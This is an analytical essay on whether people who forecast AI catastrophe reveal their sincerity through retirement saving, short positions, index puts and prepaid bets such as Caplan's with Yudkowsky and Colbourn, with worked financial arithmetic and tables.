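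In another discussion, someone said their AGI forecast had moved about twenty years earlier within a few months. They compared this to a terminal diagnosis and sought counselling. They were still saving for retirement, but they spent more freely, threw more parties, donated only to projects that reduce extinction risk and moved their career into AI. If Bloom had asked only about their pension, he would have concluded that the forecast had changed nothing.

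People who keep saving give several reasons. Some don't want to reach old age with nothing if AGI takes longer than they expect. Others want enough cash to leave their jobs and work on AI safety for a few years. One person imagines a period, perhaps only a year long, when AI can cure most diseases but there aren't enough treatments for everyone, so having money could save your life.

One contributor proposed multiplying what you would otherwise save by the chance that AI will *not* have transformed the world by your planned retirement. At a 40% chance of no transformation, you would save 40% as much. This rule assumes that savings are useless in every future with transformative AI. Even on that assumption, the formula from the last section gives a smaller cut. Planned spending in retirement should fall by about 37% relative to today's if *γ* = 2 and by about 17% if *γ* = 5. The contributor's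 early calculations also suggested saving somewhat more than the rule implied. The contributor made an exception for someone who expects to lose her job to AI soon, because she may need more savings.

### Wealthy forecasters

Elon Musk told a podcast audience in January 2026 not to worry about saving for retirement 10 or 20 years from now because "It won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He expects AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and thinks AI and robots will eventually produce enough for everyone to have whatever they want.

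Musk is worth more than $1.1 trillion. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant' in the future*, notes the contrast between his forecast and his fortune, which had just grown by about $180 billion in a day when his rocket company SpaceX listed its shares. Asked a similar question, Musk said his wealth is a percentage of the companies he built and isn't sitting in a bank account.

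Musk's shares help him control companies that he wants to run, so he has a reason to keep them even if he expects money to become useless. He also couldn't spend a trillion dollars on himself in ten years. His holdings are therefore almost no evidence of whether he believes his forecast. His advice not to save for retirement is weak evidence too, because if he is wrong, the people who followed it will be poor in old age and he won't. He also has a financial interest in promoting the forecast, since he wants 80% of Tesla's value to come from humanoid robots.

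In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (2026) rejects Musk's advice even though she calls herself an AI optimist. She says she has already bet on AI by owning an index fund, but millions of people with no opinion about AI own one too, so the fund is weak evidence of her optimism. Her position is still consistent, because people would have reasons to save if AI made them richer without making money useless.

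Some critics look at survival gear instead of savings. The Atlantic's *It's a Weird Time to Be a Doomsday Prepper* (2023) reports that Ron Hubbard, who sells bunkers in Texas, didn't think any customer had ever mentioned AI, though his phone rang every 45 seconds for about two weeks after war broke out in Ukraine. The article took this as a sign that Silicon Valley wasn't acting on its fears. But someone who thinks a superintelligent AI will kill everyone has no reason to think a bunker would help. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, gas masks and land he could fly to, in case of a lethal virus, nuclear war or an attack by AI. Since he could use the same supplies in all three disasters, they don't show how likely he thought an AI attack was.

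### The conformity reply

Defenders of forecasters who live normally often point to social pressure. People who expect an ordinary future can follow a plan that everyone around them knows: get a degree, find a well-paid job, buy a house and pay into a pension. People who expect doom have no such plan. They can find survival videos and forum advice, but the right preparations depend on whether they expect a nuclear war, a gradual loss of human control or a sudden takeover. Working this out alone is hard, so many fall back on the ordinary plan.

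Unusual financial choices can also damage relationships and make other people trust you less. Sharon Korinek said that most people look at her and her husband "like we're crazy" when they explain that their children won't be going to college.

What forecasters say about their own saving matters most when they are trying to persuade officials or funders. If a forecaster tells an official that she saves for retirement, he may decide that she doesn't believe her own forecast. If she says that she has emptied her pension to pay for travel and a stocked bunker, he may decide that she isn't a serious person and stop listening. She therefore has good reason to look as normal as possible and avoid the subject.

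The reply is a good explanation for choices that other people can see, such as where a forecaster lives, what she wears and whether her children have a college fund. It's much less convincing for pension contributions. Few people besides her employer and perhaps her spouse know how much she pays in, so she could reduce it with little risk of others noticing. She could then spend the extra pay on things she already enjoys, without a detailed plan for the end of the world.

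If the reply is right, people who want to influence governments should also keep quiet about not saving, but not all of them do. Soares, who wants governments to stop companies from training general-purpose AI systems, has told two interviewers that he doesn't save. He drew some ridicule for it from Tiarsmith (2026), who in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement* invited readers to try living on the average retiree's Social Security payment of $2,095.

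In some places, conformity would push people to save less. At the London researcher's workplace, a new employee who paid extra into a pension would have been the odd one out. If employees there copied one another, their low contributions wouldn't be independent evidence of what each believed.

Conformity can also influence what people do in private. One person who expected superintelligence said they kept saving mainly because it gave them a sense of normalcy and didn't cost them much. That could explain why a forecaster keeps making contributions that nobody else sees, as long as the cost is low. By the last section's figures, the cost is very low at a 10% chance of doom and affordable at 50%, but few people would accept it at 99%.

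### Why a pension is a poor test

Governments and employers subsidise pensions, sometimes so generously that a person who expects doom should still contribute. Suppose a forecaster pays income tax at 24% and her employer adds 50 cents for every dollar she puts into her 401(k). If she takes $1,000 of salary as ordinary pay, she keeps $760 after tax. If she puts the $1,000 into the account instead, her employer's contribution brings the total to $1,500.

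She can withdraw the money before retirement. If she leaves the job after two years and cashes out the account, she will owe 24% income tax and usually a 10% early-withdrawal penalty, which leaves her with $990 if the plan lets her keep the employer's share. Ignoring investment returns and impatience, contributing is better than taking the pay if she thinks the chance of doom within those two years is below about 23%.

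Someone who puts the chance of doom within ten years at 50%, with the danger spread evenly, sees about a 13% chance of it in the first two. She should contribute to get the employer's money, so her contributions don't count against her sincerity. Bloom's professor, who puts the chance at 99%, would see about a 60% chance in the first two years. He should take the pay instead of contributing, so contributions from him would count against his sincerity.

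Americans can also use Roth accounts, which take money that has already been taxed. Savers can withdraw their contributions to a Roth individual retirement account at any time without tax or penalty. The investment gains are tax-free in retirement, but savers who withdraw them early usually owe tax and a penalty. One person argued online that a Roth account is better than an ordinary investment account even for someone who is certain the world will end by 2030. That's roughly right for someone who may only need to withdraw her contributions, but withdrawing the gains early could leave her worse off.

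Pension accounts can also protect savings from creditors in a bankruptcy, and some colleges ignore these accounts when deciding how much financial aid to give. These benefits are useful well before retirement, so a forecaster who wants some savings for the next few years has a reason to keep those savings in a pension.

British pensions make a better test because people generally can't withdraw money from them before 55, which will rise to 57 in 2028. Employers must enrol most workers, who can then opt out. At the legal minimum, a typical worker gives up £4 of take-home pay and gets £8 in her pension, because her employer and the government add the rest. A 30-year-old who sees a 50% chance of doom in each decade has about a 15% chance of reaching 57, so her £8 is worth about £1.23 to her on average. On this calculation she should opt out, unless she would otherwise have almost nothing to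 live on in old age, when each pound would matter much more.

So a critic who wants to use pensions as a test should ask about voluntary, unmatched contributions to an account the forecaster can't withdraw from for decades. Even then, the critic would need to know about the forecaster's other savings, because someone can have an empty pension and plenty of money elsewhere, as Hendrycks's 2023 explanation illustrates.

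### The limits of self-report

The people in these stories aren't a random sample of forecasters. Soares and Hendrycks run organisations that campaign about AI risk, and journalists are more likely to write about someone who has stopped saving than someone who pays 8% of her salary into a pension every month. People who join an online discussion about AI and retirement have probably thought about the subject more than most. We can learn from these stories which reasons people give, but not how common each reason is.

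Nobody seems to have published an independent check of what these people say about their saving. The story about the London workplace comes from a writer who heard it from a researcher at a party, and the researcher was describing his colleagues' pensions as well as his own. The writer warned readers not to rely too much on his memory.

Forecasters can also say they have stopped saving when they haven't. Sceptics who distrust what forecasters say about AI would be inconsistent if they trusted what the same forecasters say about their money. A forecaster who wanted to seem sincere could easily claim to have an empty pension, knowing that sceptics look for this. An admission that she still saves is a little more believable, because it exposes her to accusations of hypocrisy.

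A forecaster who really isn't saving might not have saved even without her forecast. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults said they had enough set aside to cover three months of expenses. Many people who have never thought about AI have no retirement savings. One person in the online discussions pointed out that anyone who finds it hard to save will be tempted by an excuse not to try. A forecast of doom is a very good excuse, and a forecaster might sincerely believe it even if it isn't the real reason she doesn't save.

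We would also need to know how much money a forecaster already has. tv3.lt's *„Nustojau taupyti pensijai“*, a Lithuanian report on the Soares interview, notes that critics online call him a millionaire but that no data on his wealth are public. If he were rich, he could stop saving without risking poverty in old age, so his decision would be weaker evidence that he believes his forecast.

A survey could avoid some of these problems, but none published in 2025 or 2026 appears to ask the same people both when they expect AGI and how much they save. A small one wouldn't be hard to run. At an event on AI governance in London in 2023, the host asked roughly 70 guests to put notes on a wall chart showing when they expected AGI and how likely they thought it was to cause a catastrophe. The largest group was centred on a 25% chance in around 20 years, while a smaller group gave about a 75% chance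 of everyone being killed in around seven. The host could have added an anonymous question about whether they had changed their pension contributions since forming those views. The answers would still have been unverified, but they would have included people whom journalists had no reason to interview.

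## Market positions: whether a worried forecaster should be short

Tax breaks and employer contributions make pensions hard to interpret. The stock market seems to offer a clearer test, because anyone with a brokerage account can bet on a fall in prices and nobody subsidises the decision. Tyler Cowen applied this test to other pessimists years before he applied it to people who worry about AI.

In *Why aren’t you busy selling short?* (Marginal Revolution, 2017), Cowen challenged people who feared that Donald Trump's presidency would end in catastrophe. He suggested that they sell all their shares, and then perhaps buy puts. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price (the strike price) until a set date. If the strike is far below the current price, the put is cheap and pays only after a crash. Cowen had asked quite a few people by then and hadn't found anyone who was short. In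 *But are you short the market?* (Marginal Revolution, 2022), he put the same question to people who thought the United States might break apart, and concluded that very few Americans are truly pessimistic.

If people with all sorts of dire forecasts almost never short the market, the reason may instead be that people rarely trade on their fears, however real. Cowen himself considered something like this in 2017, when he wrote that inertia often rules people's behaviour. If so, a forecaster who fears AI but isn't short is behaving like most other pessimists, whether or not the fear is sincere.

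### Ten replies that Cowen rejects

Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, and many of them worry about AI. In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (Marginal Revolution, October 2024), Cowen listed ten answers he had heard from them when he asked about shorting the market, and called all ten answers "first-order wrong".

Some of the ten reasons for not shorting are that a short is the wrong trade, because Nvidia shares have made the forecaster's friends rich or because life will be wonderful if the world doesn't end. Others are that a short couldn't pay off, because the end might come suddenly and money would be useless afterwards. The rest are that the forecaster doesn't know how to short the market, doesn't know when the world will end, or doesn't see why he should have to gamble.

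Cowen left most of the ten objections for his readers to refute, but he answered the complaint about gambling by saying that a short would be a hedge for someone with these views. His 2017 column contains an answer to another objection, the question of whether the stock market predicted Hitler. He wrote that markets rarely predict upsets, but that anyone who expects one is free to bet on it.

He also said that nobody had ever told him they would study finance and look for a way to short the market, or that AI would soon be good enough to explain how. He found the absence of the second reply especially odd in people who expect AI to become powerful enough to destroy humanity.

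One blogger who responded to the list asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, telling it that he saw a 10% chance of a very bad outcome 4 to 20 years away. Claude considered long-dated puts, funds that track market volatility, gold, bitcoin, and puts with very low strikes, but found nothing that suited him, mainly because of the cost of protection over such a long period. Today's models might do better, but the blogger's 10% estimate makes the problem hard for any adviser, as the arithmetic below shows.

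### The case for buying puts

Cowen gave the fullest version of his argument in August 2026, in two posts that answered Tom Chivers, the podcast host Rob Wiblin and others. It has four parts:

1. Most of the bad futures pass through a period of visible trouble before everyone dies.
2. Share prices would fall during that period, while markets still worked and people could still spend their winnings.
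3. A forecaster can prepare by spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts with strikes far below the market price. She doesn't have to borrow, and if she is wrong she loses only what she paid.
4. Only a short puts the forecaster's pessimism at stake, since shares earn a normal return whether or not she is right about AI.

He explained in a 2024 addendum on Marginal Revolution that his argument only requires prices to fall at some point once people recognise that doom might be coming, which can happen well before doom arrives. It doesn't assume that markets are good at predicting the future.

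In February 2026, Citrini Research and Alap Shah wrote a thought experiment in which such puts would pay off. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028, looking back on an economy that AI had upended. Although AI works extremely well in this scenario, the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak and unemployment has reached 10.2%, according to Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom*.

The reaction to the memo also gives Cowen some support. In *Talking with Barry Ritholtz*, the economist Paul Krugman mentioned reports that the memo had helped cause a fall in share prices the following Monday, though he said he didn't know whether they were true. If they were, a story about AI can frighten investors long before anything in it happens. But the memo was about lost jobs, and investors might respond quite differently to a warning about extinction.

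Cowen's 2026 advice is milder than his slogan. He tells forecasters to buy puts and "be long with the rest of your portfolio", so someone who followed this advice could still gain from a rising market. The puts are insurance, and many people don't insure against things they sincerely fear.

### If the likeliest outcome is a boom

Chivers thinks a boom is likelier than doom, and Cowen replies that Chivers can own shares in case of a boom and puts in case of a crash. Cowen is right if Chivers thinks markets could crash before doom arrives. If Chivers expects either a boom or sudden doom, the puts would never pay him money he could use.

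Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, explains why so many people who worry about AI are bullish. They believe that AI will be transformative and that this carries a real chance of human extinction. Their policy proposals come from the second belief, but the first matters more for their investments. Yglesias argues that, for an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. Still, he finds it a little embarrassing for them that their position isn't easier to distinguish from optimism.

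In a simple valuation, the risk of doom and faster profit growth can cancel out. Suppose an investor wants a return of *k* a year, expects profits to grow at *g*, and sees an annual hazard of doom *δ*. To her, shares are worth this year's profits divided by (*k* + *δ* − *g*). With *k* = 7%, *g* = 2% and no hazard, that is 20 times profits. If she instead sees a hazard of 7%, or about a 50% chance of doom over ten years, and expects growth of 9%, shares are still worth 20 times profits. She can therefore think ordinary share prices are fair and see no reason to short.

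Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, seems to have reached a similar figure. *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* has a chapter called "Liron's Doomer DCF Yields a 20x P/E". (A DCF, or discounted cash flow, is a valuation of this kind, and P/E is the ratio of price to profits.) The next chapter is called "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me". It would make sense for Shapira to concede on interest rates, because fast growth and a high chance of doom push share prices in opposite directions but both push interest rates up.

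Visible trouble from AI may also raise some share prices. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* notes that worries about AI-enabled hacking have helped lift the cyber-security company CrowdStrike, whose shares more than doubled in six months to nearly 200 times expected earnings. Anyone who foresaw the hacking would have profited by buying its shares. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) points out that people can correctly predict how a technology will develop and still be wrong about its economic effects.

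Wiblin raised the related problem that a forecaster may not know which shares to short. Cowen replied that if this is a big problem, the danger can't be very systemic. But a danger could be systemic without lowering a share index. A put on the index removes the need to choose companies, but the index might keep rising while AI companies grow and most others shrink. Some forecasters can even imagine share prices soaring because AI systems run the companies and trade with one another, while life gets steadily worse for people.

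### Whether other investors would notice in time

Another reply works backwards from humanity's last day. Patient investors would pay about $100 now for a machine that will pay its owner $100 on some unknown date, plus fair compensation for the wait. But if it will pay out the day after everyone dies, whoever owns it on the last day gets nothing, so nobody should buy it that day. Anyone who bought it a day earlier would have no one to sell it to, so nobody should buy it then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the machine is worth nothing today except to someone who hopes to find a more foolish buyer.

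Critics used a backward-induction argument against the interest rate trade that Chow and colleagues proposed. The trade pays only if rates rise while the winnings are still worth having, which requires many people to come to expect AGI early enough and to save less in response. One critic pictured bond traders in the last week before doom. Even those who see it coming spend the week with their families instead of trading, because a trader who is right will die before he is paid, and a trader who is wrong will look foolish and lose his job. On this view, low interest rates show that traders don't expect the public to become convinced of doom in the next few years, but not whether doom is coming.

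The backward-induction argument is sound for anything that pays only at the end. But a put pays whenever other investors are frightened enough, for good reasons or bad ones. If they panic a year before the end and share prices halve, the put's owner has a year to enjoy the money. That possibility makes the put worth something beforehand, so the argument gives a forecaster no reason to refuse puts unless she thinks such a panic is very unlikely.

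Early buyers of protection have done well before. Some traders foresaw the 2008 financial crisis and made fortunes, and at least one person who took the new coronavirus seriously in early 2020 reported huge profits from puts. In both cases, though, the disaster happened and investors survived to react to it. If AI killed everyone, a short position could pay off only if warning signs frightened investors beforehand.

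Cowen takes up this objection in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies*. A critic on Twitter had told him that AI systems would control all infrastructure before any human began to worry. Cowen pointed out that the critic was a human and was already worried. Cowen argues that anyone who thinks they can see the danger, but expects almost nobody else to see it even as the evidence piles up, is claiming an "oracle-like epistemic status". He asks why such a person is so sure if the evidence won't persuade anyone else.

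This is a strong answer to forecasters who campaign. Nate Soares wants governments to stop companies from building general-purpose AI, so presumably he thinks enough people could come to share his fears in time. If they did, and governments stopped the work, AI companies would lose much of the profit investors expect. Puts on those companies would pay out, and their holders would be alive to collect. Yglesias argues that the people and equipment now devoted to AI would find other uses, so a put on the whole market might not pay out.

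The answer is weaker against the objection that investors could be persuaded and still not sell. A fund manager might come to accept a 20% chance of doom and an 80% chance of an enormous boom. If he thinks doom would come without warning, he has no reason to reduce his holdings, so his new belief doesn't affect prices.

### What the puts cost

A put that pays only in a crash with probability *q* in a given year has to pay 1/*q* times its premium to break even on average, which is 50 times if *q* is 2% and 10 times if *q* is 10%. The required payment is smaller if the forecaster would value money more after a crash. In the earlier example, someone with *γ* = 2 who had to halve her spending valued an extra dollar four times as much, so she would need only 12.5 times the premium at 2% and 2.5 times at 10%.

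Put prices change daily, but the Black–Scholes formula, the standard way to value options, gives a rough idea of what puts pay. A one-year put on a share index with a strike 30% below today's level costs about $1.13 per $100 of shares, assuming an interest rate of 4%, dividends of 1% and volatility of 30% a year. The assumed volatility is higher than usual for an index because sellers charge extra for protection against crashes. The put pays about 7 times its cost if the index ends the year 38% lower, 18 times if the index halves, and 27 times if it falls by 60%. These figures are very sensitive to the assumed volatility. At 35%, the put costs $1.92 and pays about 10 times its cost if the index halves.

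The next table compares three forecasters. Each spreads the risk of an AI catastrophe evenly over ten years and thinks that half of all such catastrophes would come after a market crash that pays short sellers.

| Chance of AI catastrophe within ten years | Yearly chance of a crash that pays | Payment needed, if a dollar keeps its value | Payment needed, if a dollar is worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
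| 10% | 0.5% | 190 times the premium | 48 times |
| 50% | 3.3% | 30 times | 7.5 times |
| 99% | 18% | 5.4 times | 1.4 times |

If a crash means that the index halves, the put pays 18 times its premium. The forecaster at 10% should not buy it, even if she would badly need the money. The one at 50% should buy it only if a dollar would be worth much more to her after the crash. It is a bargain for Bloom's professor at 99%. The put would also pay in crashes unrelated to AI, which makes it somewhat more attractive to all three, but the forecaster at 10% would still need a much larger payment than she is likely to get.

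Cowen adds that a forecaster who buys puts out of her savings loses nothing if the world ends suddenly, because she would have died without spending those savings anyway. He is right, and this lowers the payout that people who are nearly certain of doom need to justify buying puts. For the professor, it falls from 5.4 to 4.4 times the premium. For the other two forecasters, a sudden end in any one year is too unlikely to make much difference.

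The amounts Cowen suggests are large for insurance. At $1.13 per $100 of shares, $10,000 a year would protect about $885,000 of shares. Someone with $100,000 in shares could protect all of them for $1,130, so if she spent $10,000 she would mostly be betting on a crash. To judge whether a forecaster has hedged, a critic should look at how much of her portfolio the puts cover.

Holding no shares can be more expensive than buying puts. If shares return four percentage points a year more than bonds on average, a saver who keeps $100,000 in bonds gives up $4,000 a year. "Well, I am not buying stocks!" is one of the ten replies that Cowen rejects, but a forecaster who has sold her shares out of fear may be paying more for her belief than the puts would have cost her. Many people, though, avoid shares for reasons unrelated to AI.

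### Not knowing when

Wiblin also objected that forecasters don't know when the trouble will come. Cowen replied that someone who expects calamity within ten years, and sees the evidence building up, should buy puts anyway, and doesn't need ten-year contracts. She can buy a new one-year put every year. The table already allows for this, since it compares each year's premium with that year's chance of a crash.

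But one-year puts can fail to pay out in a slow decline. In 2022, Cowen advised political pessimists to buy puts each year until they paid. American shares fell by about a fifth that year, so a one-year put bought at the start of it with a strike 30% below the market would have expired worthless. The decline in the Citrini memo lasts about twenty months, so the first year's put could expire before the index had fallen far enough, and the next one would have a lower strike.

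Funds that track expected volatility have a similar problem. One medium-term fund lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years. When volatility soared during the pandemic, the fund only recovered to its price from about three and a half years before, so anyone who had bought it earlier than that would have lost money despite being right about a crash.

Bryan Caplan suggests a different way to handle bad timing in *How to Stay Solvent Longer Than the Market Can Stay Irrational*. He imagines an investor with $100,000 who knows that the market will eventually fall from 100 to 50. Each year there is a 50% chance that it falls to 50 and a 50% chance that it rises by 20%. If she shorts $100,000 of shares each year, five rises in a row will ruin her. If she shorts only $10,000 each year, she loses $2,000 when the market rises and gains $5,000 if the crash comes in the first year, or more if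 it comes later. She would run out of money only after 50 rises in a row.

Shorting works in Caplan's example because a crash is so likely. With the same gains and losses, the first year's short is profitable on average only if the chance of a crash is above 29%, far higher than most worried forecasters would say. Caplan also warns that the strategy fails if the market is as likely to double as to halve. Many people who fear AI expect such a boom, so they have good reason to avoid shorting shares directly. A put suits them better because their loss can't exceed the premium.

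A forecaster who insured against AI itself wouldn't have to guess how share prices will react, but hardly anyone sells such insurance. Hindustan Times reports that an organisation which writes standard insurance policies has released a template that excludes many claims for damage caused by generative AI, and that the start-ups trying to fill the gap are tiny. The article attributes this to the difficulty of estimating probabilities for such new and poorly understood threats. The shortage explains why a forecaster has no AI insurance, but not why she has no index puts, which pay out after a crash whatever caused it.

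### The end-times portfolio

*The end times portfolio is long*, a November 2024 post on the blog Model Thinking, works out what a person who expects doom should own. In the version reprinted as *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?*, this person wants high spending over her lifetime, dislikes risk, and chooses among a safe bond, an AI share and a non-AI share. The bond pays a fixed return *r*. Each share has an average return and a volatility, and the covariance measures how much the two shares move together.

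In this model, the chance of doom affects how much she spends but not how she divides her savings. The reason is easiest to see with one share and one bond. If the share returns *μ* on average with volatility *σ*, she should put a fraction

(*μ* − *r*)/(*γσ*²)

of her savings into it. With *μ* = 7%, *r* = 3%, *σ* = 18% and *γ* = 2, that is 62%. The hazard of doom doesn't appear in the formula, because it reduces the value of money in shares and money in bonds by the same proportion.

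She should short the share only if she expects it to return less than the bond, as she would if she thought a crash was likely enough. Suppose she thinks the whole market will return 7% in a normal year but could halve in any year. Its average return drops below the bond's 3% once the yearly chance of a crash is above 7%. If she expects a boom, with returns of 20% in a normal year, that chance has to be above 24%. The 50% forecaster in the table, whose yearly chance of a crash was 3.3%, should still own some shares. The professor, at 18%, should be short if he expects ordinary returns until the crash, but not if he expects a boom.

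If the forecaster can trade two shares, she might short one and own the other. Suppose bonds return 3%, she expects the AI share to return 12%, and the non-AI share tends to rise 0.25% when the AI share rises 1%. She should short the non-AI share if she expects it to return less than about 5.25%, because owning it would then add more risk to her portfolio than its return justifies. Someone who thinks AI companies will ruin many other companies might expect such a low return. If the two shares tend to move in opposite directions and she expects both to beat bonds on average, she should own some of each.

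The post's result doesn't conflict with Cowen's argument as much as its title suggests. Cowen thinks a crash will probably come before doom, and a crash would lower average returns in the model. If doom comes without a crash, the model gives a forecaster no reason to short anything. The disagreement is about how likely share prices are to fall before doom, and we can't infer a forecaster's view on that from her stated probability of doom.

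The model also assumes that doom is unrelated to returns, but many forecasters believe that the most profitable AI systems would be the most dangerous. If so, AI shares would do best shortly before doom, when their owner would have little time to spend the gains. A worried forecaster should then own fewer AI shares than an optimist who expects the same profits, though she still wouldn't have a reason to go short.

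### What a short would prove

Even if a forecaster did go short, we would need to know why, because most people who bet against AI companies think the technology is overrated. Mint's *Skeptical investors are hunting for ways to short the AI frenzy* describes fund managers betting against Oracle's shares or big technology companies' debt because they doubt that the enormous spending on data centres will pay off. One of them, Mark Spiegel, shorted Nvidia because he thought its chip sales would slow, and closed the position at a small loss.

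The best known of these sceptics is Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing crash. Briefs' *Michael Burry Is Shorting AI Stocks But Tells Investors To Stay Out* (2026) reports that he held a "significant leveraged short position" in May 2026, while warning that shorting is too costly for most people. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* reports that in September he called AI companies' proposals to slow down "self-serving" and argued that their warnings are good for business. His positions alone would make him look like a worried forecaster who has taken Cowen's advice.

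A forecaster who predicts doom is a little more believable if she owns puts, but she might own them because she thinks AI shares are overpriced. Puts on the whole market that she renews every year would fit a fear of AI catastrophe better than a single bet against a chipmaker just before it reports earnings.

### What Nvidia shares show

Cowen's claim that long positions are easy bets fits an index fund better than a portfolio of mostly Nvidia shares. An investor with the Nvidia portfolio takes the risk that one company will do badly, and she can't expect a higher return for a risk she could have avoided by diversifying. If she bought the shares years ago, when fewer people expected much from AI, she bet money on an unpopular forecast.

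Buying AI shares is a bet that AI will become powerful and profitable, and an optimist who thinks the danger is nonsense would buy the same shares. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that AGI could arrive by 2027. Fortune (2025) presented the 23-year-old's $1.5 billion hedge fund as an example of how "prophecy turns into profits". The profits are good evidence that he meant what he said about rapid progress, but they would have been the same if he had expected no danger at all.

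People can also own AI shares to hedge their wages. In Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026), Cowen notes that AI creates risks for both people's portfolios and their careers, and that these risks may partly offset each other. A programmer who fears losing her job to AI has a reason to own Nvidia whether or not she thinks AI will kill her. So does a donor who wants more money to give to AI safety if AI progress speeds up.

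Forecasters who answer Cowen by pointing to their gains from Nvidia don't address his question, which was whether they believe that AI might kill everyone. Their gains show that they correctly expected AI to be a big deal. Someone who expected the same progress but no danger would have had, if anything, slightly more reason to buy, because she would have expected to live long enough to spend the money.

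## Bets in which the sceptic pays first

A forecaster could answer Cowen's question by betting on extinction itself, but not by making money on Nvidia shares. However, the loser of an ordinary bet pays once the result is known, so a forecaster who won a bet on extinction could never collect.

Bryan Caplan gets around this by paying first. In a prepaid bet, the sceptic hands over a sum at the start, and the forecaster repays it with a premium if the world survives to an agreed date. If the world ends, she has had the use of the money in the meantime. Unlike the owner of a put option, she doesn't need other investors to take fright before the end. (Economists who studied the followers of a doomsday prophecy used the same payment design.)

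### The terms

The best-known prepaid bet is Caplan's with Eliezer Yudkowsky, announced in January 2017 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still walking on the Earth's surface, but survivors in mineshafts don't count. He also nominally wins if somebody deliberately uses an AGI under their control to end the world. If either man dies first, his heirs take over the bet, but Yudkowsky's heir has to pay only after inheriting more than $200 from him.

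*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a much larger bet, made in 2024. Vasco Grilo had given most of his donations to AI safety but had come to prefer animal charities, and he wanted to raise more money for them. He approached Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, who had told him that AGI was up to five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for American inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice in January 2028.

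Colbourn has since made two more bets of this kind. In 2025 another donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch. In return, Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, and each owed only if more than a billion humans are alive on that date. The first payment has fallen due. In April 2026, Caplan announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that he had paid Colbourn $250, for which Colbourn would owe him $500 on the same terms as Yudkowsky's bet.

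| Bet | Sceptic pays | Forecaster repays, after inflation | Length | Real interest a year | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 in January 2017 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% | Open until 1 January 2030 |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 by June 2024 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 21% | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 in April 2026 | $500 | 3.7 years | 21% | Open until 1 January 2030 |

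### What the 2017 bet reveals

Yudkowsky's side of the bet is a loan that he doesn't have to repay if the world ends. We can treat him as risk-neutral, meaning that every dollar is worth the same to him, because $200 is too little to affect how he lives. Let *P* be his probability of doom before 2030, and let *d* be the rate at which he discounts future money each year for reasons other than doom. He receives $100 now and expects to repay $200 × (1 − *P*) in 13 years, which is worth $200 × (1 − *P*)/(1 + *d*)¹³ to him today. He should accept if

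*P* > 1 − (1 + *d*)¹³/2.

The next table gives the lowest chance of doom at which each bet is worth accepting. The exponent for the two shorter bets is 3.7 instead of 13.

| Yearly discount rate (*d*) | 2017 bet | Colbourn's bets with Grilo and Caplan |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | Any chance, even zero | 29% |

We can't tell from Yudkowsky's acceptance alone whether he put the probability of doom at 6% or 60%. Caplan himself described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money in the same time without betting. The shorter bets are more informative because the forecaster's impatience affects her decision less. Even so, we can infer only that her probability is above some minimum, since someone at 50% and someone at 99% would both accept.

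The length matters even more in another of Yudkowsky's bets, listed in LessWrong's *Bets registry*. The sceptic pays $100 in 2012 and gets back $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2112 if the Earth still exists in its current form and people still work and grow old. This amounts to a loan at 0.7% a year above inflation. Nearly anyone would be glad to borrow at that rate, so taking the money doesn't show what the borrower believes about the future.

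The bets reveal just as little about the sceptics. If Caplan could otherwise have earned 2% a year after inflation, the bet was worth his $100 as long as he had at least a 65% chance of being repaid. Someone who saw a 30% chance of doom but fully trusted Yudkowsky to pay could have taken Caplan's side. Grilo expected his investments to return 5% a year after inflation, so he calculated that he needed to get back 60% of what Colbourn owed him. He puts the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year, but he could have made the same bet if he had thought the chance of doom or default was 35%.

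Yudkowsky warned people not to read much into the 2017 bet. He explained in a comment under Caplan's post that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and against Donald Trump becoming president. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky thought, partly as a joke, that he might exploit their records by getting Caplan to bet on the world's survival. He wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part", but added that people might infer something from his gut feeling that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for. His books and essays are much better evidence of what he believes.

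### Why a loan is better than the bet

Commenting on Caplan's announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage either if the world ended. Financially, it doesn't differ. Suppose a forecaster can borrow $100 for 13 years at a real rate of 3%, without collateral. She would owe $147 in 2030, compared with $200 under the bet. If the world ends first, she repays neither. The loan is therefore better for her at any real rate below 5.5%, whether she thinks the chance of doom is 1% or 99%.

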